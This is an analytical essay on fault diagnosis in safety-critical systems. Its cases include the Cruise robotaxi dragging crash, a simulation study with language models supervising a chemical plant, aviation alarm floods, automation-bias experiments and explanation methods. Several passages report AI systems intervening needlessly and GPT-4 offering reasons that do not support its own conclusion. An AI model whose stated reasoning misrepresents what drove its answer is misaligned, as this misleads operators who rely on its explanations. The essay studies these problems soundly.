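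The mistake began with poor tracking of the pedestrian's position. The robotaxi had tracked her for more than half a minute, but the tracking became intermittent after the Nissan hit her. Just before the robotaxi hit her, its own body blocked most of the view from its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the neighbouring lane, according to the investigators' account quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024). The resulting track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

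The car had also stopped recognising her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference, because after a collision the system treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. It therefore still treated her as a pedestrian and got only her location wrong.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined Exponent's timings with other parts of the investigation. The main events, in seconds from the first contact between the robotaxi and the pedestrian, were these:

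| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.0 | The car loses its continuous track of the pedestrian |
| −0.3 | The car classifies her correctly for the last time |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the detector registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts its pullover |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state |
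| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The side-impact diagnosis alone was not enough to make the car move. A pullover is complete once the car is in the outermost lane, and this car was already there. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept searching for a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed still despite the wrong diagnosis.

Exponent calls the side-impact diagnosis the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. Since correcting either would probably have prevented the dragging, the events alone don't justify that ranking. The ranking makes more sense as a decision about what to repair. Koopman points out that mapping errors are inevitable, so a system that moves a car after a collision must be safe despite them.

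### A second wrong diagnosis stops the car

The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it ended early because the left rear wheel was on the pedestrian's leg and turned at a different speed from the other three. A monitor added up the difference and, according to The Autopian, reported a failed wheel-speed sensor. The speeds really did differ, so the sensor was probably the only part of this chain that had worked properly. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

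This wrong diagnosis helped because of how Cruise had linked malfunctions to responses. The company ranked "degraded states" from 1 to 5 by how well the car could still drive, and gave each rank a response that didn't depend on which part had failed. In state 1 the car finishes its shift. In state 3 it pulls over, in state 4 it slows gradually to a stop while avoiding places such as intersections, and in state 5 it stops quickly in its lane. Exponent describes the robotaxi's response as an immediate stop, though Koopman notes that it fits state 4 better, since the car took another three seconds to stop. If the engineers had ranked a failed wheel-speed sensor as state 3, the car would have responded by pulling over, which it was already doing.

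The car's software thus made two wrong diagnoses within six seconds. A measure of diagnostic accuracy would count both as errors, although the first started the dragging and the second ended it.

Exponent also compares the car with an alert human driver, who would have known that some kind of impact had happened and would not have driven on without finding out more. That driver would not have needed to know whether the impact was at the front or the side. The robotaxi moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Cruise's remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, when it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision. He adds that it shouldn't move until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath.

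Cruise recalled the detector's software in 950 vehicles. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It also states that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the new software, but it doesn't claim that the new detector would have recognised a frontal collision. In the official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the field for the cause of the defect reads "not reported". The person under the car needed it to stay still, whether or not the detector identified the collision correctly. Cruise had gone out of business by the time the American road-safety regulator closed its investigation, in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), so road use won't show how well the remedy works.

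### A language model and a rule table run the same plant

A single crash can show that a correct diagnosis and a safe outcome don't always go together, but not how often this happens. Khalid Alhazmi, who works for the Saudi chemical company SABIC, reports some counts in a simulation study, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026). Alhazmi put a language model in charge of handling disturbances in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant.

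The model works above the plant's ordinary control loops. When an alarm sounds, and otherwise every two hours, it receives a summary of the readings, their trends and the margin left before each limit. It returns one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action. It can't move a valve directly. It can:

- change a controller's target within fixed bounds
- switch on either of two protective components
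- run one of four prepared procedures, such as a 25% production cut
- do nothing
- order a shutdown

The program that proposes an action can first test it on a simulation of the plant that contains no information about the actual disturbance. A separate program then checks the proposal and may reject it.

Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios with three different patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours. In five scenarios, the basic controls are enough on their own. In three, the plant has to make a different grade of product, which the basic controls can't deliver. In the other five, the reactor pressure rises until an interlock, an automatic safety device, trips the plant (shuts it down). Those five scenarios account for the 15 episodes in which the basic controls fail.

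Claude Sonnet 5, with a large reasoning budget, kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes and identified the right cause in all 15 that tripped the basic controls. Alhazmi gave the same summary and the same available actions to a short table of rules. The table cuts production when the pressure is critical, switches on the protective components when alarms persist, and adjusts a target when a level alarm sounds. The table identified the right cause in only 2 of the 15 episodes but kept the plant within its limits in all 15.

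The rule table succeeds because most of the necessary knowledge is already built into the two protective components. One corrects the mix of reactants and the other cuts production as a limit approaches. Both come from a control strategy that another engineer published in 1996, and the "basic controls" are that strategy with the two components switched off. A supervisor that switches them back on benefits from the diagnosis that went into designing them. Alhazmi acknowledges that these episodes can be solved this way, but the abstract gives the model's 15 out of 15 without mentioning that the rule table was just as safe.

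The 15 out of 15 should also be discounted somewhat, because an episode counts as correct if any of the model's up to 12 diagnoses matches. Picking one of the twelve labels at random 12 times would include the correct one about 65% of the time. Alhazmi applied the same scoring to the rule table and reports that the accuracy of the model's final diagnosis is consistently lower.

Four of the five scenarios begin with the same disturbance, a wrong mix of reactants, so a program that always answered "feed composition upset" would presumably be right in at least nine of the 15 episodes. The rule table's score of 2 out of 15 therefore mostly reflects that nobody designed it to diagnose.

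### Three trips and 42 needless interventions

Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes with three other configurations, for a total of 156.

| Model | Right cause named at least once | Trips in 39 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 84.6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 82.1% | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.9% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.4% | 0 |

The model with the lowest diagnostic accuracy had no trips. There were so few trips that the differences between models could easily be chance, but the totals are more informative. The percentages work out to 32 episodes in which a model never named the right cause, and at least 30 of those ended within the limits. The basic controls could probably have handled many of them alone. They could have handled all six that Claude misdiagnosed at high effort, because it diagnosed all 15 hard episodes correctly.

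It would be wrong to conclude that the diagnosis didn't matter, because each of the three trips followed a wrong one.

In the first, Claude at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve when the actual fault was a wrong mix of reactants. It switched on the component that cuts production and kept adjusting targets, but the mix stayed wrong, and the plant tripped after 11.6 hours because a vessel was too full. In the same episode at high effort, Claude identified the wrong mix, switched on the component that corrects it, and cut production in stages while the correction took effect. The plant ran for the full 48 hours. This is only one pair of runs, but in it the diagnosis determined which protection the supervisor used.

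In the second episode, the disturbance would have corrected itself, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once and intervened repeatedly until one of the vessels drained and the plant tripped. In the third, GLM-5.2 first identified the right cause and switched on the right component. It then switched its diagnosis to a loss of feed that hadn't happened, and its corrections for that fault overfilled a vessel. The study's scoring rule counts this last episode as a correct diagnosis.

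The checking program caught none of this because it examines one action at a time, and each action was acceptable on its own. In the main run with Claude, the check that simulates each action's consequences never rejected anything, and Claude did just as well when Alhazmi removed all the checks. He takes this as evidence that the good decisions were the model's own. The study therefore also provides little evidence of how well the checks would protect against a model that is confidently wrong for hours.

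Unnecessary action was far more common than harmful action. Across the four configurations, the right response in 60 episodes was to do nothing, but the model intervened in 42 of them. Only one of those interventions led to a trip. In the others, the plant stayed within its limits, though a plant's owner might apply a stricter standard of harm. Even where intervention was necessary, Claude ran the reactant feed about 19% lower than the full 1996 strategy did, which gained a slightly larger pressure margin.

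The evidence comes from one simulated plant, studied by one author at a chemical company. Alhazmi didn't compare the models with human operators. A more important limit is that every dangerous disturbance had a ready-made component that could deal with it, and every cause was on the list of twelve. The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that identifying the right cause adds little to safety when engineers have already built a response that covers all the likely causes. It can't show what happens when there is no prepared response to a failure, such as a burst pipe.

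### When the cause matters

Decision theory gives an exact condition for when a diagnosis is worth having. Suppose a supervisor has narrowed the causes down to a few candidates, where p(c) is the probability of cause c, and L(a, c) is the loss from taking action a when the cause is c. Without further diagnosis, the best available action is the one with the lowest average loss. Someone who knew the cause could choose the best action for each case. The difference between the two is the value of a perfect diagnosis:

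V = min over a of Σ p(c) L(a, c) − Σ p(c) · [min over a of L(a, c)]

The second sum takes the lowest loss for each cause, so it can't be larger than the first. The two are equal only if a single action achieves the lowest loss for every cause that is still possible. V is then zero, so a diagnosis can't improve the decision as it could if the possible causes had no best action in common.

V was close to zero for the rule table's 15 episodes, at least if tripping is the only loss counted, because one routine worked for every cause. It was large for the robotaxi, which needed to stay still after a frontal collision but, in Cruise's design, to move after a side impact.

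In a cooling loop, safe action requires telling the possible faults apart in some cases but not in others. If the candidates are a worn pump and a clogged filter, turning the equipment down is a reasonable first response to both, so an operator can act on a diagnosis that lists the two together. If too little water reaches the heat exchanger and the candidates are a clogged filter and a burst pipe, running the standby pump alongside the main one pushes more water through the filter, but also more water out of the burst pipe. The operator then needs to know which of these two faults is present before acting, and a supervisor's skill at distinguishing a worn pump from a clogged filter doesn't help.

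The value of a correct diagnosis also changes with time. Turning the equipment down is the right response to a worn pump for the next hour, but the pump keeps wearing. By next week, somebody has to choose between replacing the pump and replacing the filter, and those actions conflict.

### The price of a wrong move

The best action can be very different from the one that the most likely diagnosis suggests. To illustrate this with invented numbers for the robotaxi, suppose that moving the car with a person trapped underneath does 1,000 units of harm, stopping for no reason does 10, mostly by blocking traffic, and the right decision does none.

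| Action | Somebody is trapped | Nobody is trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Move | 1,000 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | 10 |

If p is the probability that somebody is trapped, moving costs 1,000p on average and staying costs 10(1 − p). Moving is better only if

1,000p < 10(1 − p), so p < 10/1,010

which is just under 1%.

If p is 3%, moving has an expected loss of 30 and staying has an expected loss of 9.7. The most probable diagnosis is that nobody is trapped, and a classifier that always reported this in such cases would be right 97% of the time. But a car that moved on that diagnosis would do about three times as much damage, on average, as one that stayed. The supervisor therefore needs to pass on the probability as well as the most likely label, and whoever designs the response has to set the threshold according to the losses. Choosing the likelier label amounts to using a threshold of 50%, which is right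 only when both mistakes are equally bad.

The relevant probability is the chance that somebody was under the car, given everything its software had registered. The car had hit something that the software treated as a pedestrian, and the software had no consistent track of where that pedestrian was. The chance was very likely at least 1%.

A company would also need data from about 300 similar collisions, with nobody trapped in any of them, to show with 95% confidence that such a probability is below 1%. The data that NHTSA analysed included five collisions between Cruise's cars and pedestrians. Five is too few to check a classifier's probabilities at the 1% level, even if they are well calibrated on ordinary cases, so the figure has to come from simulation or judgement.

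The same numbers support Koopman's case for waiting. At p = 3%, V is 9.7, because a perfect diagnosis would eliminate the expected loss of the better action. If blocking the lane adds a loss of 1 per minute, the car could wait more than nine minutes for a remote operator and still have a lower expected loss than if it acted at once, provided the operator could reliably tell whether anybody was under it. A less reliable check would justify only a shorter wait, but the operators in this case were connected within seconds. One of them later described seeing the pedestrian land on the hood and hearing the bumps.

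### Where stopping is itself a hazard

When diagnosis is difficult, engineers might prefer a safe state that works for every cause. Railways come closest to having one. As Alhazmi notes, driverless metros can run without staff on board because a train can respond to trouble by coming to a safe halt. A supervisor that can respond this way has to detect a fault but doesn't have to isolate it, and detection is usually easier.

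The car industry has a similar idea, the "minimal risk condition", which both of Cruise's responses were meant to achieve. Koopman explains that, despite the name, the industry's definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk needn't be minimal in any objective sense. A stopped car can still be in the wrong place, and according to a paper from the California State Assembly, incidents in August 2023 included Cruise cars freezing at intersections and blocking emergency responders. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged Cruise's engineers to get cars out of traffic quickly. If so, the pullover that injured the pedestrian resulted partly from an effort to correct the cars' tendency to stop too readily.

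In the expected-loss example, such a situation raises the loss from a needless stop. If the car is blocking an ambulance and that loss is 500 instead of 10, the threshold rises from about 1% to 33%. Moving would then be justified even with a substantial chance that somebody was trapped. Most people would find that hard to accept, which suggests that 1,000 was too low a loss for dragging a person. Raising it to 100,000 lowers the threshold to about 0.5%. The calculation doesn't determine what the losses should be, but using it requires somebody to write them down before a crash.

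A system that stops regardless of the fault's cause may therefore still need information about its surroundings. A car that should stay still in a quiet street would have to move if it were on a railway crossing. Cruise's design accounted for this in state 4, where the car avoids intersections as it slows down.

Chemical plants have a shutdown that does not depend on the cause, but operators try hard to avoid it. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, an interlock shuts the plant down when the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa, whatever made the pressure rise. It worked in all 15 episodes that defeated the basic controls. The language models' three failures also ended with an interlock shutting down the plant, triggered by a vessel level. A failure in Alhazmi's study therefore means lost production and the danger of shutting down and restarting, which is when many process accidents happen. He also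 counted an orderly shutdown as a failure. His results show how well a supervisor can avoid relying on the interlocks, which remain in place as the last line of defence.

Some systems have no safe stop. An aircraft can't halt in mid-air, and a nuclear reactor continues to produce heat after the chain reaction ends. If the cooling loop served a reactor, turning the reactor down would reduce the heat but not eliminate it, and switching off the pumps would be dangerous whatever the diagnosis. The operator would have to keep the water running while finding out whether a pipe had burst or a filter had clogged.

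## What do operators need from a diagnosis, and do explanations help?

An operator whose screen shows "worn pump" has to work out what is wrong, what else it could be, what to check, what to do and how much time is left. The label helps with the first question, but the others require information that a classifier doesn't normally output.

In the cooling loop, even the time left before cooling runs short depends on the cause. Suppose the valve's resistance has fallen steadily by 0.07 a week for nine weeks, from 1.50 to 0.87. At that rate, the valve will be fully open, at 0.50, in a little over five weeks. If the pump is worn or the filter is clogged, the flow will then start to drop and the equipment will overheat. If the meter reads low, the true flow will by then have risen to about 11.7 litres per second, and there will be no shortage of cooling.

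Five weeks is enough time to call a technician, but in the next two cases people had between a few minutes and a few hours, and their instruments showed far more symptoms than causes.

### A closed valve on a screen that showed it open

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and by late morning only one unit was still running. According to Direction risques chimiques' *Explosion et incendies*, a Belgian government summary of the accident, an alarm for low liquid level in that unit led to several valves being closed. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut although the control room showed it as open. Several columns and vessels then overfilled.

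Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that operators later tried to open the valve, but their system already showed it open. When they realised something was wrong, they tried to vent the excess to the flare, which burns off unwanted gas. The flare system was overloaded, and a corroded pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid. The explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

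*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by the British safety regulator HSE, lists an excessive number of alarms among the causes because they made the operators' response less effective. Engineers call this an alarm flood. It happens because each alarm goes off at its own limit, regardless of the others, so one blocked outlet can set off alarms in every vessel connected to it. HSE also found that the screens gave no overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

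After the accident, IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, advised plants to have no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor and to document the response to each one. This would help operators decide how to respond, but would help less in finding the fault, since the shut valve probably raised no alarm while the control system registered it as open. Sorting the alarms by time or priority would then have shown only the fault's consequences. A mass balance would have been more useful, because it could show that liquid was entering a vessel but not leaving through a valve registered as open. Consistency-based diagnosis works by detecting such contradictions, and its candidate faults would have included the valve and its position signal.

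### One faulty sensor, several alerts

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS pushed the nose down when the left sensor wrongly indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. That sensor read about 20° higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and about 59° higher on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

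The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the effects of this one fault in the cockpit. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. Alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. After the crew retracted the flaps, the aircraft began to trim itself nose-down, and it did so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.

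A different crew had flown the same Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight, with the same sensor error, and landed safely. They worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitude and a runaway stabiliser. The captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again for the rest of the flight. He had learned what to do, but not why the trim was moving. After landing, he reported symptoms to an engineer: the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The sensors were still 20° apart when the aircraft took off on its last flight.

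Boeing had tested how pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS command, but its simulator test reproduced only one clear symptom, the trim movement. The test left out the false sensor reading, so the pilots did not have to deal with the shaking column or the disagreement alerts. The real fault produced several symptoms that pointed to different checklists. Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that crews would readily recognise the problem and act immediately.

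American rules already required that crews be able to understand alerts when several appear together. The NTSB went further and recommended diagnostic tools that prioritise failure indications and present them more clearly. *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* reproduces the recommendation, under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would first develop design standards with industry and human-factors experts, then require the tools on transport aircraft. An NTSB official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that alarm saturation had also misled crews in very simple aircraft.

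The recommendation doesn't specify a design. A useful tool would presumably tell the crew that the two angle sensors disagree, that this may be causing the airspeed and altitude alerts, and that the trim may move by itself. But such a message is itself a diagnosis, and it would sometimes be wrong.

### Experiments with an aid that is sometimes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured it in a task much like an operator's. The 56 participants, all engineering students, trained for a day on a simulated spacecraft life-support system and passed a test on it. Nine malfunctions could occur, such as a blocked valve, a leak or a defective sensor. The students had to identify the fault and send the right repair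 order, while also logging a reading every minute and responding to a signal.

One group of 14 worked without help. The other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault. It did only that for one group, also listed the actions to take for another, and carried out those actions for the last once the student confirmed. The researchers warned everyone that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses, which they could do for most faults by opening two to four readings. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

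| | No aid | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Aid acts once confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults identified at the first attempt | 91% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Time to identify a fault | Longer | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time with oxygen out of range | Longer | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Workload, as rated by students | Highest | Lower | Lower | Lowest |
| Wrong answer when the aid was wrong | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

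The top row leaves out the fault that the aids got wrong. For every other fault, the aids made students faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. On the fault the aids got wrong, 18 of the 42 students who used one (43%) followed its diagnosis, although almost everybody without an aid solved that fault. The differences between the three aids on that fault were too small to support any conclusion. Worryingly, the students whose aid did the most confirmed its diagnoses about eight seconds sooner than students with the other two aids, even though all three gave the same diagnoses.

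These figures allow a rough estimate of when such an aid is worth having. With the aid, students were right in about 100% of cases when it was right and in 57% when it was wrong. If it is wrong in a share w of cases, their overall accuracy is

100(1 − w) + 57w

which equals the unaided 91% when w is about 21%. By this measure, an aid that is wrong in one case in twenty is a clear improvement. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, however, and it uses people's reaction to a first error. After several errors they would presumably check more carefully.

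### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 did not check it. The other 11 opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but they spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down noticeably at this point.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students and the aid that acts once confirmed. They stopped the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asked what each student had just seen. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four couldn't correctly recall what they had looked at, and three of those four reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't clearly say why he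 had followed it anyway.

An explanation screen that shows operators more evidence helps those who would not otherwise have looked at it, but it may do little for those who look at the decisive number and misread it as what the diagnosis led them to expect.

### What made people more careful

In the second experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The number of correct diagnoses in between, 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

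The earlier error also had a lasting effect on behaviour. Those students later checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and they kept this up even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

Experience with one kind of failure in a diagnostic aid does not prepare operators for another kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students on a similar simulation and analysed the results of 23. During training, one group experienced two faults for which the aid gave no alarm, and an equal group was only told that the aid might fail. When the aid later missed a fault, 18% of the first group overlooked it, compared with 80% of the second. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of all the students followed it, and the training made no difference. The first group had learned to distrust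 the alarm but still trusted the diagnosis. A plant that trains its operators with simulated missed alarms should therefore not expect them to question a wrong diagnosis.

Students whose aid left the control actions to them kept improving at those actions, while students whose aid had performed them did slightly worse when they had to take over again. But an aid that only gave a diagnosis misled students about as often as one that did everything. Manzey and colleagues also describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the wing or tail, in which a wrong aid did more harm if it recommended a response than if it only reported where the ice was. The results may differ because the tasks did, or because groups of 14 are too small to show a moderate effect.

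Making checks easier is probably worth some effort too. In the first experiment, students carried out 98% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, and 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. The group with the most automation skipped these interventions most often, even though they are needed in the cases that are hardest to diagnose correctly.

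Students in a laboratory for a few hours can't stand in for licensed operators who have spent years with a tool that is nearly always right. But professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. The pilots in the icing study performed worse with a wrong aid than with none. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. In the later experiment, two students still followed a wrong diagnosis after an earlier wrong one, but the drop from 9 to 2 suggests that the right training can make the bias much rarer. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) studied 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians who received both correct and incorrect AI advice. It traces many of their wrong decisions to how they monitored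 their own reasoning while weighing the advice.

### Five explanations of the same wrong verdict

The experiments varied how much the aid did, but no version gave reasons for its diagnosis. The cooling loop can illustrate how different kinds of explanation might help or mislead. Suppose the flow meter shows 10 litres per second when the true flow is 11. As before, the valve is further open, the pump pressure is low, and the water leaves the heat exchanger at 29.1°C instead of 30.0°C. The supervisor's classifier does not use the temperature and wrongly outputs "worn pump". The percentages in the table are invented.

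| Explanation | What the operator sees | Can the operator notice the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked variable list | Valve position 60%, pump pressure 40% | Hardly, because both readings really are abnormal |
| Rule trace | The valve is further open and the pump pressure is low, so the pump is worn | Only by realising that the rule leaves out the temperature |
| Propagation path | The pump wears, its pressure drops, and the controller opens the valve | Hardly, because the story accounts for every reading it mentions |
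| Contrast with the next-best cause | A low-reading meter would look the same, except that the water would leave at about 29°C instead of 30°C | Yes, by reading the thermometer |
| Recommended check | Put a portable flow meter on the pipe: 10 L/s means the pump, 11 L/s means the meter | Yes, if there is time |

The ranked list never mentions the flow meter, whose reading is normal, though it does show engineers that the classifier ignores the temperature.

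The propagation path is the most persuasive of the five and arguably the most dangerous. It correctly describes the physical effects of a worn pump, so the operator might reasonably take it as evidence that the pump is worn. But an equally good explanation starts with a meter that reads low, which makes the controller open the valve, so more water flows and the pump pressure drops.

Contrasting one possible fault with another gives the operator a claim that can be tested. The contrast requires knowledge that the classifier lacks, which here could come from the signature matrix that engineers drew up for the loop. It also has to include the real fault. If a pipe is leaking and the supervisor compares only the pump with the meter, the operator may accept whichever of those two fits better.

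A recommended check takes longer but provides new information, as the Lion Air captain's test with the trim switches did. De Kleer and Williams's program chose measurements only by how much they would reduce uncertainty, but an operator also has to consider how long a measurement takes and whether it is safe.

Even a good contrast could fail if operators look at a reading but misjudge it. In the life-support experiments, three students looked at a low nitrogen flow but remembered it as normal, although that reading should have shown them that the aid was wrong. An operator might likewise glance at 29.1°C and see "about 30". One remedy would be to require operators to type in the temperature before confirming the diagnosis, and to compare their entry with the temperature expected under each cause. Manzey and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that it would address the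 right problem.

### When a filter makes explanations plausible

Raw attributions are hard to read under stress, so researchers have tried to improve them before operators see them. *Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026), a doctoral thesis, turns SHAP output into short texts and drawings on a pump's performance curve. Amin checks the explanations against engineering knowledge, including the laws that relate a pump's speed to its flow and pressure. The thesis also shows that LIME can give two different explanations of the same case, which is a good reason to check explanations before rewording them.

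Li and Groth discuss filtering explanations with a functional model, which goes further than rewording reasons because it removes some of them. For the loop, this might remove "room temperature" from the reasons for "clogged filter", because room temperature does not help push water through the filter.

Filtering makes the list more useful as a short guide to what to inspect, but worse as an explanation of the classifier. Suppose the classifier relied on room temperature because the clogged-filter examples in its training data happened to be recorded in summer. The operator could have seen from the unfiltered list that the verdict depended on something irrelevant. The filtered list looks sensible, but the verdict is no better. Filtering can thus make an explanation more plausible but less faithful. A safer design would show the operator when filtering had removed an important reason, or withhold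 the verdict when it removed too much.

Engineers can also use physical knowledge before the system reaches a diagnosis. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch, 2026) diagnoses faults in recordings from test benches that connect real car electronics to a simulated vehicle. The program measures how far and how early each signal departs from a healthy run. A graph drawn up for the vehicle links each possible fault to the signals it affects directly and those it affects later. The program scores each fault using these signals, giving the most weight to those affected directly. A language model then combines the scores with similar past cases, ranks the possible faults and writes an explanation.

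The best model ranked the right location first in 90% of cases for a petrol engine and 94% for an electric vehicle. Diagnosis was easier in these tests because every faulty recording had a matching healthy run of the same drive, which a plant operator doesn't have. The scoring could also work poorly for a fault like the low-reading meter. The meter's direct signal, the flow reading, looks normal once the loop has settled, so the most heavily weighted evidence would count against the true cause.

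### Language models that put a diagnosis into words

A different approach uses a physics-based program to make the diagnosis and a language model only to explain it. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes a system from Argonne National Laboratory that connects GPT-4 to PRO-AID, a diagnostic program based on residuals. PRO-AID determines which residuals are significant and which fault would produce that pattern. GPT-4 receives these results and a list of the sensors and components that each residual depends on, and answers the operator's questions.

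In a test on a loop that purifies liquid sodium, staff added 10°C to the output of one thermocouple, and about a minute later five residuals became significant. The pattern matched a fault in that thermocouple, and GPT-4 reported this correctly, along with the sensors involved in each residual.

The answers to further questions were less helpful. Asked why PRO-AID had cleared the other faults, GPT-4 wrote that they would have triggered a different set of residuals. That is true, but the operator can't do much with it. According to the list GPT-4 had just printed, all five active residuals also depend on one flow meter, so they don't show by themselves that the thermocouple is at fault rather than the flow meter. Some inactive residual must have ruled out the flow meter, but the answer doesn't identify it.

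In another exchange, GPT-4 reached a correct conclusion but gave reasons that didn't support it. For the faulty thermocouple, it cited a larger spread in the readings and a drop in a measure called spectral entropy as possible signs of a fault. For a healthy thermocouple, it described a growing spread, less consistent readings and falling spectral entropy, but concluded that the sensor was operating normally. Dave and colleagues count this answer as correct, although an operator who followed its reasoning would have inspected a working sensor.

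So the wording can misrepresent a diagnosis that is faithful to the physics. An engineer can check for this in this case, because PRO-AID's residuals exist independently of the text. A fixed template could list which residuals fired, which did not, and which candidates each one ruled out. It would be duller to read and couldn't answer arbitrary questions, but it couldn't add a reason that PRO-AID never used.

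When the language model makes the diagnosis itself, there is no separate calculation to check its explanation against. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a model's written reasoning can be incomplete, made up after the fact, or only weakly related to what determined its answer. Its diagnostic system therefore keeps records during the diagnosis. Several language-model "experts" examine data from a failed computer system and record the evidence, the findings they draw from it and the competing causes. They then break each cause into testable claims. Each claim ends up as supported, contradicted or undecided, and the diagnostic system ranks the causes by support minus contradiction. If it can't separate them, it can declare the case stalled and recommend what to check next.

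In one incident, a data centre had a surge of connections, heavy load and storage symptoms. A version of JustDiag without these records concluded that the disks were saturated and closed the case. The full version favoured the explanation that the surge had overloaded an application, but kept two alternatives open and identified a check that would distinguish them. This is close to what an operator needs, since it gives the other possible causes and what to check.

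Across 66 real incidents, the records raised the average score for the final answer from 51.0 to 57.7 and the score for the process from 44.0 to 50.5. Another language model gave both scores by comparing the answers with engineers' written accounts. The process score is higher for answers with features such as evidence links and alternatives, which JustDiag's output includes by design. The system also marked 61 of the 66 incidents as resolved, which seems high given its average answer score of 57.7, presumably out of 100.

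In a smaller test on 10 incidents, Bi and colleagues removed the links between findings and evidence. The process score fell from 53.8 to 35.4, but the answer score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. The system could still write a reasonable diagnosis with no evidence to back it up, and a reader who saw only the final report would have had little chance of noticing.

JustDiag took more than seven and a half minutes per incident on average, about two minutes longer than the version without the records. That may be acceptable in a data centre, but it is longer than the six minutes of repeated trim commands on Lion Air flight 610.

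### Do explanations earn trust?

Developers often justify explanations by saying that they build trust. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how University of Bristol researchers added SHAP, LIME and two similar methods to detectors of cyberattacks on the SWaT water-treatment testbed. The researchers claim that the explanations increase operators' trust. The article gives figures only for the detectors, which together caught all but one of 41 attacks, and mentions no test with operators. Dave and colleagues and Bi and colleagues didn't test their systems with operators either.

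More trust is an improvement only if people accept correct diagnoses more often without also accepting more wrong ones. In the first life-support experiment, students accepted nearly every correct diagnosis and 43% of the wrong ones. An explanation could hardly have raised the first figure, so to help, it would have had to lower the second. A plausible explanation could just as easily raise it, as the propagation path for the worn pump suggests. The icing study offers some indirect support for this concern, because pilots did worse when a wrong aid also recommended an action. It is not direct evidence that explanations mislead, since the aid did not give reasons for its recommendation.

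A direct test would give one group of operators only a diagnosis and another group the same diagnosis with an explanation, and would include a wrong diagnosis. Such studies are expensive because each person can experience a first failure only once. To detect a fall from 43% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, researchers would need about 63 people in each group, which helps explain why they recruit students.

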